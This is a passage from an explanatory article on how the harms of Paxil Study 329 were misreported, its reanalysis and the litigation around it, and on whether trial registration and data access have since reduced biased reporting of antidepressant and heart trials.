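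In 2025 the lawyer George Murgatroyd, who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier. He argued that they were selling the public a deceptive product by charging readers up to $41.50 for the article. The journal attached an expression of concern to the article on 30 September, a few weeks after he filed an amended complaint.

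The notice said only that people had raised concerns and that a further review was under way. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* quotes Doshi's complaint that the notice didn't say what the concerns were. Murgatroyd and Jureidini believe the lawsuit prompted the notice. The academy would not discuss details of the review but called the notice an interim measure.

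A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good, something people normally buy for personal or household use. The judge therefore did not rule on whether the article was misleading, and Murgatroyd may file a revised complaint.

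As of July 2026, the journal had not announced a result from its review, and Murgatroyd was preparing another lawsuit, according to Healy. The journal had said it would follow the recommendations of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct. Healy has seen no evidence that the committee is investigating. The article remains published with the expression of concern attached, and other papers have cited it 451 times.

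### How much such trials weigh in the evidence today

A misleading article can also distort reviews that combine it with other trials. In their August 2026 network meta-analysis, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues examined how far the evidence in adolescents depends on older trials with serious flaws.

They included only trials for which they could trace the average score, spread and number of patients in each group back to an original source. Four trials qualified out of 4,249 records. The newer antidepressants in those trials did not significantly beat placebo. Fluoxetine, for example, had an estimated advantage over placebo of 0.15 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 worse to 0.39 better.

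Only desipramine, an older drug, had a significant advantage, and it was very large at 1.80 standard deviations. The result came from a 1998 trial that supplied data on 36 patients, all of whom had completed the treatment. The size of the effect depends heavily on the reported spread of the scores. Patients on desipramine finished 3.78 points better off on the Hamilton scale, and dividing by a standard deviation of 2.10 gives 1.80. In another of the four trials, which used the same scale, the standard deviations were 4.5 and 4.9, which would make the same difference about 0.8 standard deviations. When Gong and colleagues removed the desipramine trial, no drug in the network was significantly better than placebo.

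Study 329 did not affect these estimates. Gong and colleagues put it in a supplementary analysis because its results came in a form they could not combine with the others, and they rated it at high risk of bias. Their review therefore can't show how much the 2001 article distorted earlier reviews, but it shows that a single weak trial can produce the only positive finding in a small body of evidence.

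Gong and colleagues call their review exploratory because they did not register it in advance and chose their main question and eligibility rules after they had begun. They also warn against concluding that antidepressants don't work in adolescents, since the intervals include a small benefit as well as no effect.

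## What the reanalysis of Study 329 found about harms

Outsiders could spot the switched outcomes in Study 329 by comparing documents, but the trial's harms were harder to check. Someone had to read what the doctors at the 12 centres had written about each adolescent to find out whether paroxetine had been "generally well tolerated", as the 2001 article concluded.

### How outsiders obtained the patients' records

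In 2013 Peter Doshi and other researchers proposed *restoring invisible and abandoned trials* (RIAT), a way to deal with trials that companies had left unpublished or misreported. According to Healy, they called on sponsors and investigators to publish such trials properly, and proposed that independent researchers do it if nobody responded. In June 2013 they asked GSK whether it planned to correct any of its trials, including Study 329. GSK gave no sign that it would, so Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed Study 329 themselves. As far as they knew, they were the first outside team to use RIAT on a misreported trial.

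GSK's website already had the study report and seven of its appendices, one of which listed each patient's adverse events. The reanalysis team also wanted the eighth appendix, which contained the case report forms. GSK approved the team's analysis plan in December 2013 and, after long negotiations, gave the team access to the forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages with names removed.

The researchers could read the forms only through a remote desktop, which they called "the periscope". It showed one page at a time, and they couldn't print or annotate pages. In practice only one person could do the reading, and reading a third of the forms took about a thousand hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing. One form contained a sheet listing pages 114 to 223 as absent, with no reason given.

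The team therefore checked the forms of 85 patients who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others who, according to the study report, had become suicidal. Of these 93 patients, 31 had taken paroxetine, 40 imipramine and 22 placebo. Choosing these patients was a sensible use of limited time, since people who leave a trial early have often had problems with the treatment, but it meant the sample was not random.

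### Events missing from the company's list

At each visit, the investigators were supposed to ask an open question, such as whether the patient had felt different in any way since starting treatment. They recorded the answers in the case report form. The company's list of adverse events should have included everything they recorded, but it left some events out. For the 31 paroxetine patients, Le Noury and colleagues found 159 adverse events in the forms and 136 in the list. The corresponding counts were 77 and 67 for the 22 placebo patients, and 257 and 240 for the 40 imipramine patients.

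The list therefore lacked 14% of the events on paroxetine and 13% of those on placebo. These similar shares suggest carelessness more than an attempt to protect the drug. The missing events differed somewhat in kind, though, since 12 of the 23 on paroxetine were psychiatric, compared with 4 of the 10 on placebo.

### How suicidal acts became "emotional lability"

The company coded the investigators' descriptions of adverse events with its own dictionary, the adverse drug events coding system (ADECS), which it had derived from an FDA dictionary. The protocol had not specified a dictionary. Most of the suicidal thoughts and acts that investigators described appeared in the study report and the article as "emotional lability", which ordinarily means rapid changes of mood. Sharma and colleagues later found suicide attempts recorded under the same phrase in reports of other antidepressant trials.

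Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events with MedDRA, whose terms stay closer to the investigators' own words. A research assistant first copied those words into spreadsheets, and the coders chose terms before anyone added the drug names. MedDRA has terms for suicidal thoughts and attempted suicide. It also codes a sore throat as a sore throat, whereas the company had coded it as pharyngitis, an inflammation. The team argues that even this could matter, because a sore throat in someone taking this kind of antidepressant can be a sign of muscle spasm, a problem of the nervous system rather than the airways.

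The article then combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under the heading "nervous system". In the study report, headaches had been under "body as a whole". Healy argues that headaches and dizziness were so common that including them hid the difference between the drug and placebo. The article's numbers support this. It reported 115 nervous system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or about 1.7 times as many per patient. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or 3.8 times as many per patient. Readers could have done this subtraction themselves, but only if they already suspected a problem.

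The article also reported only the events that affected at least 5% of patients in a group, which for paroxetine meant at least five of the 93 patients. Such a threshold can hide even a common problem if coders spread it over several terms, as with the heart problems in the invented diabetes trial. Le Noury and colleagues give the example of agitation, which a coder might also record as anxiety, nervousness or emotional lability.

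### How many adverse events each account contained

| Account of the trial | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Company's study report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |

The reanalysis counted 82% more adverse events among patients on paroxetine than the original article did. The total comes from recoding the company's list of events for all 275 patients, and it excludes the 23 extra events found in the case report forms. It includes events that occurred while patients were coming off the pills. The company had assigned some of these to the trial's later phase.

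The totals in the middle row may be too low. In the table that Le Noury and colleagues published, the entries from the company's report to regulators add up to 459 for paroxetine, not 338, and 307 for placebo, not 277. The printed totals for both groups leave out a row labelled "other", although the imipramine total includes it. If the higher figures are correct, the company's report already contained nearly as many paroxetine events as the reanalysis, and most of the missing events were lost between that report and the article. The way the events were labelled would still be a problem.

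### Five, seven or eleven suicidal patients

The most important disagreement is over how many patients had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves. Le Noury and colleagues did not run statistical tests on harms, but the relative risks and intervals below follow from their counts.

| Account of the trial | Paroxetine, of 93 | Placebo, of 87 | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Extra cases per 100 patients on paroxetine |
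|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.6 to 39 | 4 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.8 to 52 | 6 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.2 to 23 | 10 |

Some of the increase came from recoding and some from counting patients for longer. One patient stopped paroxetine and attempted suicide three days later. The company had classed this patient as a dropout from the six-month continuation phase that followed the main study, and recorded the reason as an "adverse event including intercurrent illness". Le Noury and colleagues moved the case into the main study's 30-day follow-up and recorded the reason as a suicide attempt.

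The number of suicidal patients on paroxetine rose from 5 in the article to 11 in the reanalysis, and the number on placebo rose from 1 to 2, so the relative risk hardly changed. But the larger counts are much harder to dismiss as chance. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least as large as 5 against 1 would arise about one time in five (*P* = 0.21 in an exact test), and one at least as large as 11 against 2 about one time in 50 (*P* = 0.02). A reader who compared only the relative risks would miss that the article understated the evidence of harm.

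A doctor would also need to know how many patients the drug might harm. The article's counts imply one additional suicidal patient for about every 24 treated with paroxetine, while the reanalysis implies one for every 10 or 11. Both figures are imprecise because so few patients on placebo became suicidal. One more such patient would have reduced the reanalysis's relative risk from 5.1 to 3.4, and one fewer would have raised it to 10.3. Le Noury and colleagues classified one of the two placebo cases as only possible.

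Zarin and Tse say the case report forms made the recoding possible, but for the suicidal patients this seems to overstate the forms' role. Le Noury and colleagues attribute the count of 11 to the study report and cite where it details each case. The listings and narratives in the company's own report were therefore enough to double the published count. The forms were needed to find events that nobody had copied into the listings and to check why patients had left the trial.

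### Other ways to lose a harm

Le Noury and colleagues list ten barriers to accurate reporting of harms. Five affected the counts above: failing to copy events from the forms, using an idiosyncratic dictionary, splitting one problem among several terms, grouping serious problems with minor ones, and printing only frequent events. The other five mostly concern how people interpret the events that remain.

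One way to discount evidence of harm is to require that it be statistically significant. The article, and later GSK, set aside unfavourable results on harms because the difference between paroxetine and placebo was not significant, although the protocol had called for simple descriptive comparisons. Undercounting makes this much easier. As the suicidal cases show, a relative risk that is significant when all the cases are counted can fail the test when half of them are missing.

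If a report ignores severity, a group that had mild headaches can look the same as one that had breakdowns. In Study 329, investigators rated 70 events on paroxetine as severe, compared with 26 on placebo. Of these, 32 on paroxetine and 6 on placebo were psychiatric. Patients' reasons for leaving the trial also indicate severity, if the records are accurate. In the main phase, 11 patients withdrew from paroxetine because of adverse events. The company attributed six of these withdrawals to "intercurrent illness", a term that suggests a physical illness such as flu, and none to suicidality. After reading the forms, Le Noury and colleagues attributed five of the 11 to suicidality.

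The reanalysis also found questionable reasons recorded for patients leaving at the end of the eight weeks. Investigators had recorded that six patients on placebo left because the treatment wasn't working, although their depression scores were low enough to count as a response. Some had scores of 2 or 3, which indicate almost no depression.

Investigators also judge whether the drug caused each event, and articles can use these judgements to play down a difference between groups. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo. The 2001 article reported that the treating investigator had attributed only one of the 11 cases to paroxetine. But no one can tell from a single patient whether a drug caused a suicidal crisis, which is why trials have a placebo group. Some investigators also knew which treatment the patient had taken before they made the judgement.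 One knew that a patient was on placebo and still called a suicidal event "definitely related" to the treatment, reasoning that the placebo had failed to help.

Other medicines can hide a drug's side effects by causing adverse events in both groups. About a quarter of the paroxetine patients and 30% of the placebo patients had taken other medicines in the month before they joined the trial. Among patients who had taken other medicines, those on paroxetine had 1.25 times as many adverse events per patient as those on placebo, compared with 1.48 times as many among patients who had not.

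The last barrier is ignoring what happens when patients stop taking the drug. The protocol included a period of 7 to 17 days for reducing the dose, which the article did not analyse separately. Le Noury and colleagues found 15 psychiatric events, eight of them severe, among 19 patients coming off paroxetine in this period. There was one psychiatric event among nine patients coming off placebo, and there were two among 32 coming off imipramine. The groups were small, and many patients were stopping because they felt ill, but the pattern fits withdrawal from paroxetine. A doctor who saw only the eight-week results might have mistaken withdrawal symptoms for a return of the depression and prescribed more of the drug.

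### The original authors' objections

When the reanalysis came out, nine of the original authors, including Keller, sent a letter to journalists and professional organisations. Healy (2015) published the letter with a reply in *Study 329*. The nine authors objected that MedDRA had not been available when they did the study, and that their own system was based on what the FDA then used. They wrote that it was not surprising that someone could do better with methods developed in the 15 years since.

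This is a fair defence of using an old dictionary, but not of the article. The investigators had already described the suicidal events in plain words, so the article could have mentioned them without MedDRA. Healy asked whether ADECS had required coders to use "emotional lability" or had offered another term, and whether any of the authors still had a copy. If ADECS offered no better term, the coders did nothing wrong, but an author who had read the original descriptions could still have explained in the article what "emotional lability" covered.

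Study 329's authors may have vouched for the drug's safety without seeing the records that judgement depended on. In *What happened to those suicidal in study 329?*, Healy quotes an email that Keller sent to some co-authors in June 2004, when New York was suing GSK. Keller wanted it to be "crystal clear" that the company had not given the investigators the case report forms and narratives that others had used since the article came out.

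The nine authors also complained of a double standard, because Le Noury and colleagues had demanded strict statistics for benefits but had run no tests for harms. Healy replied that researchers design trials to detect benefits, so a real harm may not reach statistical significance. He is right, but the nine authors have a point too, since readers need some way to judge whether 11 cases against two could be chance. They suggested confidence intervals as an alternative to *P* values, and these would have addressed both concerns. The interval for suicidal patients excludes equal risk, but it allows anything from a slight increase in risk to a 23-fold one.

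In a later letter to the BMJ, Keller and colleagues alleged bias and a lack of blinding, and cited a reanalysis by Bridge and colleagues that had found no significant difference in suicidality between paroxetine and placebo. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, answered that both coders had been blind to treatment and that Bridge's group had relied on the misleading 2001 article. That article's count of 5 cases on paroxetine and 1 on placebo could not have produced a significant difference, so a later analysis that used it had the same weakness.

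### How secure are the new counts?

Recoding requires judgement, and Le Noury and colleagues name three patients whom others might reasonably not classify as suicidal. They also acknowledge that others could assign events during the dose reduction to a different phase. If all three patients were on paroxetine and none belongs in the count, which is the least favourable assumption for their result, there would be 8 cases against 2, a relative risk of 3.7, and the difference would no longer be significant (*P* = 0.10). The finding therefore depends on a few disputable cases, although even this count has more suicidal patients on paroxetine than the article reported.

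The team also read the forms of a larger share of patients on paroxetine (33%) and imipramine (42%) than on placebo (25%). If a drug makes people leave a trial, checking the dropouts will uncover more hidden events among those who took it. This would have biased a comparison based on the forms alone, but the main totals came from the study report, which covered everyone. The reasons for withdrawal are more likely to be biased, because the team revised them using the forms.

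Several of the researchers had competing interests. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that Healy was an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases and that Jureidini did paid work for a law firm suing GSK. Some of the researchers were also discussing a book on the case with a publisher. They received no specific funding for the reanalysis. They acknowledge that a team like theirs may seem biased, since doubts about the original article had brought some of its members together. Blind coding and an analysis plan approved by GSK offer some protection against bias. The researchers also posted their spreadsheets online so that critics could recode the events.

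GSK did not dispute the main finding on suicidality. In a statement reproduced in WAMES's *Seroxat study under-reported harmful effects on young people*, the company said it seemed consistent with the long-standing view that such drugs increase the risk in young people. Warnings had been on the label for more than a decade, so GSK did not believe the reanalysis affected patient safety. In Scientific American's *Analysis of Antidepressant Paxil Finds Data on Teen Risk Was Held Back*, Doshi asked whether the warnings would have come earlier if the data had been available when the original article came out. GSK's reply is reasonable for 2015, but doctors were prescribing paroxetine to children during the three years between the original article and the FDA's warning.

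In 1998, before the article was published, the FDA's website showed that no one had demonstrated the drug's safety and effectiveness in children, as Sasich (2015) pointed out in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, a letter to the BMJ. That should have made doctors cautious, but they could not have learned from it that patients in the trial had become suicidal.

The participants may have known less than the regulators. In 2014 the reanalysis team asked GSK what it had told those who became suicidal during the trial. According to Healy, James Shannon of GSK made clear that the company had not informed any of them about the risk, and said that the participants' investigators and doctors were responsible for their care. Trials normally divide responsibility this way, but a doctor can't easily tell a former patient that a drug may have caused a crisis if the doctor's main source is an article that calls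 it "emotional lability".

### What the FDA found when it pooled the trials

The FDA had faced the same coding problem more than a decade before the reanalysis. *Duty to Warn* recounts that in 2003 the agency advised against paroxetine for depressed young people until it could examine more data. In a second advisory that October, the FDA said preliminary data suggested more suicidality on antidepressants than on placebo. But the companies had coded suicidality inconsistently, so the FDA could not simply add up their tables. It asked suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events under one standard scheme, without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

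The number of cases depended heavily on how events were classified. FDAnews' *ANTIDEPRESSANTS MAY INCREASE SUICIDE RISK IN CHILDREN, SAYS ARTICLE* reports that of 209 suicide-related events, 89 met the main definition of suicidal behaviour or thoughts and 120 were only possible cases. For all the drugs and conditions together, the relative risk was 1.95, and *Risk of Adverse Behavioral Effects With Pediatric use of Antidepressants* gives its confidence interval as 1.28 to 2.98. A doctor who treated 100 young patients for a short time might expect one to three additional cases of suicidality.

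The pooled excess is far smaller than the 10 extra cases per 100 patients that the Study 329 counts imply, but the two results do not conflict, because the interval for the relative risk in Study 329 runs from 1.2 to 23 and includes the pooled estimate of 1.95. Small trials often overestimate the harms they detect, so the pooled figure is the better guide to the size of the risk. It is also less open to the charge of bias, because the agency had no stake in a lawsuit and the experts applied the same rules to every company's trials.

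Pooling was essential because individual trials had too few suicidal events to detect a difference reliably. In *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*, the FDA's report of the analysis, Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin calculated the risk from 20 trials. Only one, the multicentre Treatment for Adolescents With Depression Study (TADS) of fluoxetine, showed a significant increase by itself. The research teams for the other 19 could each have truthfully reported no significant difference, and doctors who read all 19 articles might have concluded that the drugs were safe.

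TADS was publicly funded, but critics have found similar problems in its later reports. According to Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, nine of the 12 cases that one report counted in the placebo group were in patients taking fluoxetine. When critics sorted suicide attempts by the treatment patients were taking, they found 17 on fluoxetine and one without it. Counting patients by their assigned group, known as intention-to-treat, would have revealed deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials, but it can hide a harm if patients assigned to placebo later take the drug. The critics' method also has a weakness, because patients who switch to a drug may be the ones who are getting worse.

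In 2004 the FDA required a *boxed warning*, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents taking antidepressants. It did not ban such prescriptions. FDA researchers quoted in MDedge's *Antidepressants raise suicide risk, data show* said the agency was using the label to ask doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need, because untreated depression is also dangerous. The agency later extended the warning to everyone under 25, according to Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007).

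### The continuing dispute over antidepressants and youth suicide

Pooled trials show more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young people on antidepressants than on placebo, but there is still disagreement about what this means. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining link between antidepressants and suicidality children and adolescents* describes one alternative explanation, that patients on the drugs become more communicative, or draw more attention because of other side effects, and so report more of their existing suicidal behaviour. This could account for some additional reports of suicidal thoughts, but it is a less natural explanation for attempts that put someone in hospital, because staff would probably learn about those in either group.

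A larger disagreement is over whether the benefits justify the risk. NEJM Clinician summarises a pooled analysis of 27 trials in which the response rate among depressed patients was 11 percentage points higher on an antidepressant than on placebo, while the rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was one point higher. For anxiety disorders, response was 37 points higher and suicidality 0.7 points higher. Given these numbers, many doctors would offer the drugs and watch the patient closely. Mark Olfson, a Columbia University psychiatrist who had worked on neither version of Study 329, said in Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* that the reanalysis did not change the overall evidence in favour of these drugs for adolescent depression. Another psychiatrist told the newspaper that hardly anyone still gave paroxetine to children.

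Critics reply that the figures for benefit come from the kind of trial that people have learned to distrust because of Study 329. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Plöderl argues that fluoxetine, the drug with the best record in children, now appears clinically equivalent to placebo, and that treatment guidelines have not taken this into account. Even one additional suicidal patient in 100 is too many if the benefit is close to zero, but the risk may be worth taking if 11 in 100 patients really do recover who otherwise wouldn't have. Much of the argument about harms therefore depends on the unresolved argument about benefits.

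The trials also can't show whether the drugs change how many young people die. Nobody killed themselves in the trials that the FDA pooled, but these involved only roughly 4,000 patients. If half of them took an antidepressant, the true suicide rate among those who did could still be as high as 1.5 per 1,000 over the few weeks that a trial usually lasts, which would be terrible. Many trials also excluded the patients at greatest risk, as Study 329 did with anyone who had a definite plan for suicide.

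Researchers have to use observational data to study deaths. The Pink Sheet article describes a study by Robert Gibbons and colleagues, which found that youth suicides rose in the United States and the Netherlands after the warnings, as prescriptions fell. They suggested that the warnings might have led to deaths by discouraging treatment. This is a serious possibility, but many things besides prescriptions can change a country's suicide rate from year to year, and the study could not show that the young people who died would otherwise have taken the drugs.

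Both sides were still adding to the debate in October 2026. On 15 October Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new and updated safety information for patients taking antidepressants, after an extensive review with patients, families and independent experts. Six days later Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, accepted that concerns about prescribing the drugs to children were legitimate. But they concluded from studies of individual patients that antidepressants seem to protect adults against suicide and do not increase completed suicides among younger people. That conclusion is compatible with the FDA's finding, because most people who have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide do not die by it. A count of deaths would therefore leave out an adolescent who became suicidal on paroxetine in the 1990s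 and survived.

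## Whether trial registration and data access reduced the bias

Lawsuits helped expose what was wrong with the articles on Vioxx and Study 329, but only years after doctors had relied on them. Since about 2000, governments, journals and regulators have introduced rules meant to prevent such problems or catch them sooner. Published trials seem to match the underlying results better than they used to, at least on benefits, but it is much harder to tell which rule caused the improvement.

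### What each remedy is meant to stop

*Registration* means that the sponsor enters a trial and its primary outcome in a public register before the first patient joins. Even an unpublished trial then leaves a public record, and anyone can check whether a published article's main outcome is the one the sponsor registered. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations then rose by 73% over five months in 2005, according to the 2022 update by Turner and colleagues.

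Registration shows that a trial exists but does not disclose its results. In 2007 the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act made registration compulsory for most drug trials in the United States. It also required sponsors to post a basic table of results, generally within a year of finishing the trial, whether or not a journal published them. The table must list every serious adverse event by treatment group. Sponsors can omit less serious events that affected no more than 5% of any group. They also still choose the coding terms, so a suicide attempt coded as "emotional lability" would appear in the table only under that term.

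Clinical study reports give outsiders far more detail. The European Medicines Agency has released them on request since 2010 and began publishing them routinely for new drugs in 2016, although it paused routine publication for most drugs between 2018 and 2023. Some companies also let approved researchers analyse patient-level data, usually on a secure website. With these data, researchers can recode the adverse events themselves, as the team that reanalysed Study 329 did.

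Standards for reporting harms apply to the journal article itself. In 2004 the CONSORT group added to its guidance that authors should explain how they collected, coded and analysed adverse events, and shouldn't simply write that patients tolerated the drug well. Only journal editors can enforce these recommendations, and many don't.

The newest remedy is to publish the letters in which the FDA tells a company why it has turned down a drug. The agency kept these letters confidential for decades, so the public usually knew only what the company chose to announce. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only about one in seven of the agency's objections. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters, and that September it promised to release new ones soon after sending them.

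### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking before-and-after result comes from publicly funded research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They recalculated each trial's result on its primary outcome using the same statistical test. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

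None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Registration could have caused the drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin found some support for this in the 25 later trials, 12 of which reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to call that measure primary, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome. That is almost the same share as before 2000.

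The trials' start dates weaken the case for registration. By the start years that Kaplan and Irvin give, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their investigators registered them before publication but can't have done so before the trials started. Registering late could still have limited what they reported if they did it before seeing the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the start.

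The explanation also requires outcome switching to have been common in the earlier trials, with many researchers naming a primary outcome after seeing which one worked. Seven of the 30 articles didn't specify a primary outcome, but even if all seven were among the 17 successes, 10 of the other 23 trials (43%) would still have been positive. Study 329 shows that outcome switching can happen, but Kaplan and Irvin didn't compare the old heart trials with their protocols to see whether it had.

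Meanwhile, much else had changed:

| Feature of the trials | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before publication | 0 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Article specified a primary outcome | 23 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Article accounted for patients in a flow diagram | 5 of 30 | 14 of 25 |
| Compared the treatment with placebo | 18 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
| Main outcome was a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or a narrowed artery | 16 of 30 | 4 of 25 |

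The last row, a rough sorting of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, shows that a shift towards harder outcomes can't explain most of the drop in successful trials. Preventing heart attacks is harder than lowering blood pressure, so trials that measure illness and death should fail more often. But the success rate fell just as steeply among those trials alone, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

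Better medical care is a more serious alternative explanation. By the 2000s, patients in both groups of a heart trial were probably already getting good treatment, which left less for a new drug to improve. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of its large trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at about that time. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design doesn't allow a causal conclusion.

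These were also not company-run trials, although companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later 25. Registration does not seem to have removed the advantage that company-funded trials have. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* examined registered heart trials with disclosed results and found that 30 of 55 industry-funded trials (55%) met their main objective, compared with 7 of 28 others (25%). Some of that gap may not reflect bias, because a trial counted as a success if it showed that a drug was no worse than its rival, which can be easier than showing that it is better. But registration can't stop a company from choosing a question that it expects to produce a favorable result.

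Null results may also have kept rising after registration became normal. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* found non-significant main results in 3 of 5 fertility trials published in four leading journals from 2010 to 2015, and in 9 of 12 from 2021 to 2025. Those journals had required registration since 2005, so the requirement can't easily explain a later rise. But the first period included only five trials, so there may be no real trend.

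### Newer antidepressants

Turner and colleagues had a better standard of comparison than Kaplan and Irvin because they could check each article against the FDA's own assessment of the trial. Their 2008 study found that most unsuccessful antidepressant trials were either missing from journals or presented there as successes. In 2022 they repeated the study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, which the companies had tested in 30 trials with 13,747 patients.

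The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals published seven (47%) in agreement with the FDA. For the older drugs the figure was 11%. The improvement is large, but the four drugs differ a great deal:

| Drug | FDA approval | Trials | Not positive, according to the FDA | Of these, published accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | February 2008 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
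| Vilazodone | January 2011 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Levomilnacipran | July 2013 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Vortioxetine | September 2013 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

None of vilazodone's five unsuccessful trials appeared in a journal. Its benefit over placebo was 0.28 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.16 in the FDA's data. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the articles and the FDA's reviews agreed almost exactly.

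Across all four drugs, the average benefit was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. The articles therefore exaggerated it by about a fifth, compared with about a third for the older drugs. The gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because the agency approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies rarely hide those results.

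Two of the desvenlafaxine trials show how a company can publish unsuccessful trials and still mislead readers. Each trial failed on its own. The company combined them in one article and changed how it handled patients who dropped out. The planned method carried forward each dropout's last score, while the new one estimated the missing scores with a statistical model. The combined result was significant, and the article featured it in the abstract. Under the planned method, the combined benefit would have been 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone would not have made the result significant. The separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results section, which few people reach.

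The list of trials in the 2022 paper suggests that registration may have improved reporting by making trials harder to hide. The list gives no registry number for eight of the 30 trials, and those eight include all six that never reached a journal. Among the unsuccessful trials, journals accurately published six of the eight with a registry number but only one of the seven without. However, five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so they may reflect one company's decision. They may also be older than the trials with registry numbers.

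The whole comparison has the same problem, because companies plan a drug's publications as a set. The study is closer to a comparison of four newer drugs with 12 older ones than of 30 trials with 74. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients instead of 148, and a large trial at many clinics is harder to leave unpublished. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but concede that the lawsuits and publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

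The 2022 paper cites research that also found less publication bias among heart and diabetes drugs approved after the 2007 law. But that research covered only "pivotal" trials, a label that companies and regulators often apply after a trial has succeeded.

All of this evidence is about benefits. Turner and colleagues did not examine whether articles had become more accurate about harms, but they suggest that future research do so.

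### How many sponsors post their results

Posting trial results has become more common and faster. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found results for 36% of the completed trials in ClinicalTrials.gov from 2007, compared with between 8.7% and 24.5% for earlier years. The median time to post fell from 29 months for the 2007 trials to 12 months for those from 2015 and 10 months for those from 2020. These medians somewhat understate the delay for recent trials, because they exclude trials with no posted results, and slow trials from 2020 had had less time to post.

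The register includes many trials that the law doesn't cover, so these figures don't measure compliance with it. An audit by Nicholas DeVito and colleagues, published in the Lancet in 2020, looked only at trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials, and within the one-year deadline for 41%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they have staff whose job is to comply with regulations.

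The government can punish sponsors that miss deadlines but rarely tries. According to Turner and colleagues, by the time of their paper it could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law but had collected nothing. They blame a lack of political will. They also note that many journals that officially require advance registration still publish trials that sponsors registered late or not at all.

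When sponsors do post results, the register is a much better source on serious harms than the journals, as the comparison of 202 trials described earlier showed. This is probably because the register's fixed form requires sponsors to fill in a table of serious adverse events for every group, while a journal article includes such a table only if its authors choose to.

### The dispute over Auvelity

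Registration did not prevent a current dispute over Auvelity, an antidepressant that combines the cough suppressant dextromethorphan with an older antidepressant, bupropion. Bupropion slows the body's breakdown of dextromethorphan. The FDA approved Auvelity for depression in 2022, and Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that the agency approved it for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia in April 2026.

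ASCEND, one of the trials behind the first approval, compared Auvelity with bupropion alone for six weeks in 2018. Its sponsor, Axsome Therapeutics, published it in the American Journal of Psychiatry as *Effect of AXS-05 (Dextromethorphan-Bupropion) in Major Depressive Disorder* (2022). The article reported that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 60, fell 4.9 points more on Auvelity than on bupropion. In its announcement, Axsome called the trial pivotal and the benefit rapid, substantial and statistically significant.

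The doctor Kevin Kennedy disputes this in a 2026 letter to the same journal. In a post about the letter, *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, Kennedy describes spending more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, and says they showed that the agency had judged ASCEND negative.

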